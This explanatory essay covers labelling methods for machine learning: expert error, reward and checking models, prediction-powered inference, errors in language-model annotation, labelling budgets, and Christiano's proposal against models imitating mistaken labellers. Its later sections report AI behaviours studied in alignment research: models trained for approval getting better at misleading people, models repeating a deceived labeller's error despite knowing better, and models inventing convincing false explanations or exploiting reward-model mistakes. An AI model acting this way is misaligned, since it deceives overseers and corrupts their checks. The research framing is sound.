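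A careful panel of experts with enough time for each case avoids many careless mistakes, but its members may still share an error because they learned the same methods. Specialists had checked and approved the FrontierMath problems before a later review led to changes in 42 percent of them.

A shared method can mislead experts, as with knee X-rays. Radiologists grade the severity of osteoarthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which is decades old and was developed in white British populations. In a group of 4,172 American patients with or at high risk of the disease, Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced the gap only to 9.7 points, so most of the difference seemed to come from causes outside the knee.

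Researchers then trained a neural network to predict the patients' own pain scores, instead of the radiologists' grades, from the X-rays. They used 25,049 images for training and development, and tested the network on 11,320 images of other patients. When they adjusted for the network's score, the racial gap fell to 6.1 points.

| Difference in pain | Share explained by radiologists' grades | Share explained by the network |
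|---|---|---|
| Between Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Between lower and higher incomes | 16% | 32% |
| Between less and more education | 8% | 30% |

More radiologists using the same scale wouldn't have found this, however closely they agreed. Patients report their pain without using the scale, so its faults don't affect their reports. The mix of patients in the training data also mattered. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the radiologists' grades did, while networks trained on equally large but diverse sets explained an average of 4.9 times as much.

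Reported pain is a good label for how much a patient hurts but a poor one for knee damage. UNC School of Medicine's *Drs. Amanda Nelson, Kelli Allen Comment on a Study Using A.I* points out that pain also reflects psychological and social factors, including stress caused by racism. The network helps separate these factors from knee damage because its only input is the image, so it can predict only the part of the pain that the image gives some sign of. It explained only 16 percent of the variation in pain, compared with 10 percent for the grades, and the researchers couldn't tell which features of the knee it relied on. They found that it still predicted pain within racial and income groups, so it probably hadn't merely learned to recognise those groups.

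The researchers already had labels for every patient in the study, but they still needed a student model because they wanted to know something they couldn't learn from the labels alone.

### The argument against a second model

The argument that a trusted method makes a second model unnecessary has three premises:

1. The method is right on every relevant input.
2. It is affordable at the volume needed.
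3. It is available when someone needs the answer.

If all three hold, anyone can use the method to get a label. A second model would at best give the same labels, and could add mistakes of its own. But "second model" can refer to a student, a reward model or a checking model, and whether each is needed depends on different premises.

| Second model | What it does | Premise that usually fails |
|---|---|---|
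| Student | Imitates the method and labels new cases in its place | Availability, or cost |
| Reward model | Stands in for the method while another model trains | Cost at the volume needed |
| Checking model | Looks for another labeller's mistakes | Being right on every input |

A *student* is worth training when the labelling method can't supply every label people need, or can't do so in time or at a reasonable price. The outcome of an election is an excellent label for training a forecasting model, but it arrives too late to be a forecast. Snorkel's final model is useful because the labelling functions it learns from abstain on many examples. A student can also be cheaper to run or work without a connection. If a program already adds numbers correctly, there is no point in training a network to imitate it without one of these reasons.

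A *reward model* is useful mainly because training needs so many marks. In the arithmetic experiments, each of 500 updates used four answers to each of 64 questions, so one training run needed 128,000 marks. At five minutes per mark, a person would need about 10,700 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. People can instead rate far fewer answers and let a reward model trained on those ratings mark the rest. Trustworthy raters improve the reward model's training labels, but they don't remove the need for a reward model, and the answering model can still exploit whatever it gets wrong.

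A *checking model* has no errors to find if every label is right. If some are wrong, its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the labeller. A trusted method can replace the checking model if it takes little time and money to use. Otherwise, a model can choose which cases to send to the trusted method, as in the audit of ImageNet's labels, and the model's judgments don't have to be final.

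The three premises are hardest to satisfy together on difficult questions. Outcomes are known only late, experts are expensive, and fast programs can check only what someone has specified.

### Where the reward model was dropped

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the clearest case of a labelling method replacing a second model. Its checks are cheap and need no human annotators, so the premises about cost and availability hold, and that part of training doesn't need a reward model. The premise about accuracy holds only approximately, as the verifiers' error rates showed. Removing the reward model eliminates its mistakes, but errors in the verifier and the reference answers remain.

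Developers still used second models for other purposes even where verifiers worked well. DeepSeek trained small models on its large model's solutions because the large model was expensive to run, and a more accurate verifier would not have lowered that cost.

Language-model judges have also partly brought back the reward model's role. According to Gupta and Joshi, developers rely on these judges and on rubrics as they extend the method to medicine, science and open-ended writing. The judges mark answers during training, as a reward model would. They can misjudge an answer, and the rubric itself can contain the wrong criteria.

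### A few trusted labels and many from a model

Developers and researchers often have a trusted method that they can afford for a few hundred items, and a model that can label all of them. They don't have to choose between the two if they only want an average, such as the share of comments that contain hate speech. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the labels like this:

estimate = mean model label over all items + mean of (trusted label − model label) over the trusted sample

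For example, a model labels 100,000 comments and marks 30 percent as positive. Trusted annotators then label a random sample of 500, with these invented results:

| | Trusted label positive | Trusted label negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model label positive | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| Model label negative | 10 | 340 | 350 |
| Total | 120 | 380 | 500 |

The labels disagree on 50 of the 500 comments, or 10 percent. The model wrongly marked 40 comments positive and 10 negative, so the mean correction is (10 − 40)/500, or −0.06. The corrected estimate is 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24, or 24 percent.

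The trusted sample gives 24 percent by itself, but the model's labels correct for chance in which comments were sampled. If the sample had happened to include more positive comments, the model might have marked 34 percent of it positive and the annotators 28 percent. The trusted labels alone would then give 28 percent. The combined estimate would still be 24 percent, because the model's labels on all 100,000 comments show that the sample has too many positives.

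This makes the combined estimate more precise. With trusted labels alone, the standard error is √(0.24 × 0.76/500), or about 0.019. In the combined estimate, only the correction varies from sample to sample. The correction is −1, 0 or 1 for each comment, with an average of −0.06 and an average square of 0.10, so the standard error is √((0.10 − 0.06²)/500), or about 0.014. Reaching that precision with trusted labels alone would take a sample of about 950 comments.

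The method allows for systematic mistakes as well as random ones. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, write the corrected value for each item as

*g* + (*S*/*π*)(*Y* − *g*)

where *g* is the model's label, *Y* is the trusted label, *π* is the chance that the item enters the trusted sample, and *S* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. With 500 items out of 100,000, *π* is 0.005, so each sampled correction counts 200 times. Averaged over all the samples that could have been drawn, the corrected value equals the trusted label, however bad the model is. This requires random sampling with known probabilities. If annotators picked the 500 easiest comments, the guarantee would no longer hold.

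The method corrects only the average. The other 99,500 comments keep their model labels, and about one in ten of those labels is still wrong. This is fine for a social scientist measuring how common hate speech is on a website, but not for a doctor who needs a diagnosis for each patient, or for training that needs a reward for each answer.

Poor model labels can also make the estimate less precise than one based on trusted labels alone. With the same average correction of −0.06, this happens once the model and the annotators disagree on more than about 19 percent of items. *Design-based supervised learning* can reduce this risk by using the trusted labels to fit a further model, which predicts the trusted label from the language model's output and other information about the item. These predictions replace *g* in the formula. If the language model's labels are of little use, the further model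 can learn to give them little weight.

Wang and Li compared these methods on several sets of text, using GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B as labellers. The models gave a probability for each category instead of a single label. Wang and Li wanted to estimate how categories of text differed between groups, such as how much more hate speech appeared on Twitter than on Reddit. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, with the range across the three models.

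| Texts and trusted labels | Model labels alone | Direct correction | Learned correction | Trusted labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments, 300 | 3.84–5.16 | 4.84–5.78 | 4.66–4.81 | 5.23 |
| Reports of protests, 450 | 3.46–4.06 | 4.38–4.53 | 4.09–4.30 | 5.19 |

Direct correction was worse than trusted labels alone for two of the three models on online comments. Learned correction was better in every case, including on a third set of texts, news sentences. Rounding the probabilities to single labels increased the error of both kinds of correction for every model and dataset.

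The uncorrected model labels were the most accurate on the protest reports, because their bias happened to be smaller than the sampling error from 450 trusted labels. But on the news sentences, Qwen's uncorrected probabilities had an error of 16.8 points, compared with 12.35 for trusted labels alone. A researcher with no trusted labels could not tell which of these cases applied to their data.

Learned correction was therefore the most dependable method, though not always the most accurate, and it needs one more model.

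### When 100 human labels are better than 100,000 from a model

Precise labels with a small bias can be worse than a few noisy ones for deciding whether an effect exists. Suppose 24 percent of the comments in each of two groups of 50,000 are truly positive, but a model marks 24 percent of one group and 25 percent of the other as positive. The false one-point difference is more than three times its standard error of about 0.27 percentage points, so it would be statistically significant in a standard test.

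A researcher with 50 trusted labels from each group would rarely make this mistake, because the standard error is about 8.5 points and only a large difference counts as significant. But they would also miss most real effects. Even a true difference of 10 points would be significant only about one time in five.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured these errors in *Large Language Model Hacking*, the replication of 37 annotation tasks mentioned earlier. They used 13 million labels from 18 language models to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They compared each conclusion with the one that human labels supported. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of hypotheses, and small models for about half.

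With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was about 10 percent. When researchers combined human and model labels without a statistical correction, the rate was 30 to 40 percent, even with 100,000 model labels. Corrections such as design-based supervised learning lowered the false positive rate to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was still about 20 percent.

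This looks less favourable to corrections than Wang and Li's results, but the two studies measured different things, and an estimate can become more accurate on average without reaching statistical significance. The studies also used different tasks, and Wang and Li's models were newer. Someone who wants to avoid announcing a false discovery has good reason to rely on the human labels, but adding the model's labels can improve the estimate of a rate.

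Baumann and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth. If the annotators shared a mistake, a model that avoided it would count as wrong, so the results show how well model labels reproduce the conclusions drawn from human labels. They also found no relation between how well annotators agreed on a task and how often model labels led to wrong conclusions on it. A team therefore can't assume model labels are safe for a task just because human annotators agree on it.

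Few researchers seem to check the labels they get from language models. One review covered 93 papers that tested or gave advice on language models as annotators for social science. Of the 85 that recommended using them, 48 didn't address validation.

### How to divide a labelling budget

Training a classifier raises a similar choice between a few good labels and many poor ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested how to divide a fixed budget between the two in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using models that are now old. They priced a correct label at $1 and a label from a small model at $0.10. They trained the student, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on the cheap labels first and then on the correct ones.

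| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels from the small model |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

They describe three regimes, which depend on the budget. With a very small budget, the developer should buy only cheap labels, because the student could still learn more from additional cheap labels than the budget allows. With a large budget, the developer should buy only correct labels. In between, a mixture works best. The $257 budget, for example, pays for about 1,200 cheap labels and 135 correct ones. The student learns roughly what the task is from the cheap labels, and the correct ones then improve the student more than further cheap labels would.

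The prices were invented, and the boundaries between regimes moved with the quality of the cheap labels and the size of the student. Larger students needed fewer correct labels. GPT-4o mini reached 92 percent on a broad test of knowledge after training on ten examples, although its earlier training may have made that test unusually easy for it. A large supply of trusted labels made the teacher unnecessary, but every regime still involved a student.

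If a developer has several cheap labellers, trusted labels can also show how to weight them. Li and Cai prove a bound on how many this takes. When the developer chooses the weights using *n* trusted labels, the student's expected average squared error exceeds that of the best possible weighting by at most

*v*²*d*/*n*

where *v*² is a limit on the average square of the trusted labels, and *d* measures how much the developer doesn't know about the best weights. For *m* labellers, *d* is at most *m* − 1. If all labels lie between −1 and 1, *v*² is at most 1. With five labellers, 400 trusted labels are then enough to keep the excess error to 0.01. With 20 labellers, it takes 1,900.

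They also prove that no way of choosing the weights can beat this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The factor is large, so the number of labels actually needed could be well below the bound. In simulations, the excess error did grow in proportion to *d*.

Beyond some point, it is better to train on the trusted labels alone. In Li and Cai's simplest setting, this point is at roughly

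*σ*²(*D* − *d*)/*R*

where *σ*² is the random error in the trusted labels, *D* is the effective number of features the student has to learn, and *R* is the error that even the best mixture of cheap labels leaves. With values of 1, 104 and 0.1, and *d* equal to 4, the cheap labels stop being worthwhile at about 1,000 trusted ones. This agrees with what Mallen and Belrose saw in practice, although Li and Cai's proofs cover only students whose predictions change in proportion to the labels, and all their experiments used synthetic data.

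### Labels that rule out imitation of the labeller

Better labels don't necessarily stop a model from predicting its labeller. Christiano considers a model that understands events better than the people who label them. It could put its own knowledge into words or predict what the labeller would write. If the labeller has been deceived, a model that predicts the labeller will repeat the mistake, even if it has the correct information.

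Adding examples of such deception with corrected labels may not solve the problem, because the model can learn to predict whoever made the corrections. A more careful labelling process would improve the answers, but the model could still learn to imitate that process, and people still can't include examples where the process itself goes wrong.

Christiano's proposal uses two labelling processes. In the simple one, a person on the scene answers the question. In the complex one, people gather camera footage, many witnesses' answers and computer records, perhaps with help from other models, and work out the best answer they can. He imagines having both processes label each example separately and keeping only the examples on which they agree. A second, larger dataset includes these examples and adds perhaps a tenth as many in which the complex process caught a mistake by the simple one.

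The model has two outputs, which share its knowledge of the world. One learns to give the correct labels in the larger dataset. The training method assumes that both outputs give the same answers on the examples where the two processes agreed. The hope is that one output will translate the model's knowledge honestly while the other predicts the simple process. The examples with corrected mistakes then show which output is honest, because the one that predicts the simple process gets them wrong.

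The agreed examples are meant to remove the advantage of imitation over honest translation. Normally, a model that knows a lot about people needs little extra machinery to predict their answers, whereas honest translation requires learning what all the words mean. Christiano measures this complexity as the length of the shortest description, in bits. In his illustration, honest translation takes 10,000 bits, predicting the complex process takes 2,000, and predicting the simple one takes 1,000, so training that favours short descriptions would lead to imitation.

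But if the model already has an honest translation, it can infer a lot about how people use language from the fact that their answers match that translation on the agreed examples. This saves about 10,000 bits, because the model no longer has to learn that information separately. One honest output and one that predicts the simple process then take 10,000 + 1,000 − 10,000 = 1,000 bits in total. Predicting the complex process takes 2,000 bits, so honest translation becomes the shorter description.

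Christiano calls this a "somewhat-heroic set of assumptions" and expected few of the details to last. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up he worked on, describes several ways the savings could go to something other than honest translation. For instance, a model could use the same condition to save on its description of the training data, and then have no reason to learn to translate honestly. One attempted repair required agreement on every question that people should be able to understand, not only on the training examples. But a model could satisfy this by representing people who understand nothing, a problem the post calls "basically fatal" to the repair.

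The proposal therefore remains an idea about what training might favour, not a working method, but it does identify a problem that accurate labels alone don't solve. Commenters on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* add that even a dataset of true answers rewards some imitation of the labeller, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways and the model has to choose the wording the labeller would use. One suggestion is to train only on comparisons where one answer is unambiguously worse.

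### How a method becomes trusted when nobody can check the answers

A developer can't directly measure a labelling method's accuracy on questions that nobody can answer reliably. One alternative is to test the method on questions that someone else can check. In *sandwiching*, people without the relevant expertise supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts judge the result. The non-experts stand in for today's experts supervising a more capable model. Mallen and Belrose describe sandwiching as a response to the difficulty of measuring accuracy when nobody can answer reliably.

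Debate is one method researchers have tested in this way. Two models argue for different answers, and a judge who lacks some of the information decides between them. Mallen and Belrose cite experiments in which more persuasive debaters led to better judgements. This is encouraging because models trained for approval without an opponent became better at misleading people. But the experiments established debate's accuracy only on questions whose answers the experimenters knew. Using debate on harder questions assumes that the judge will have the same kind of disadvantage as in the experiments.

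People trust some methods, such as proof checkers, because they understand the rules and can inspect the program. They can rely on a proof checker for theorems that no one has proved before, without testing it on a sample of new theorems with known answers. This trust extends to hard cases, but only for the question that the rules cover. People can check forecasts by waiting, but a method will have a record on short-term questions long before anyone can test it on questions about the next 50 years.

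Christiano suggests the less demanding standard that training labels shouldn't be wrong in any way the model can identify. In his example, a person counts the chairs in a room and misses a hidden one. If the model can't detect that chair either, the wrong label doesn't teach it to give the person's answer instead of its own. If it can detect the chair and predict that the person will miss it, predicting the person's answer becomes the better strategy, and with a large enough dataset, training will favor that strategy even if its advantage is small.

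Developers could look for such mistakes by asking the model why a label might be wrong and checking whether its explanation is plausible. Christiano acknowledges that the model might invent a convincing but false explanation. By this standard, labels that were good enough for one model may not be good enough for its successor, which can detect more of the chairs that people miss.
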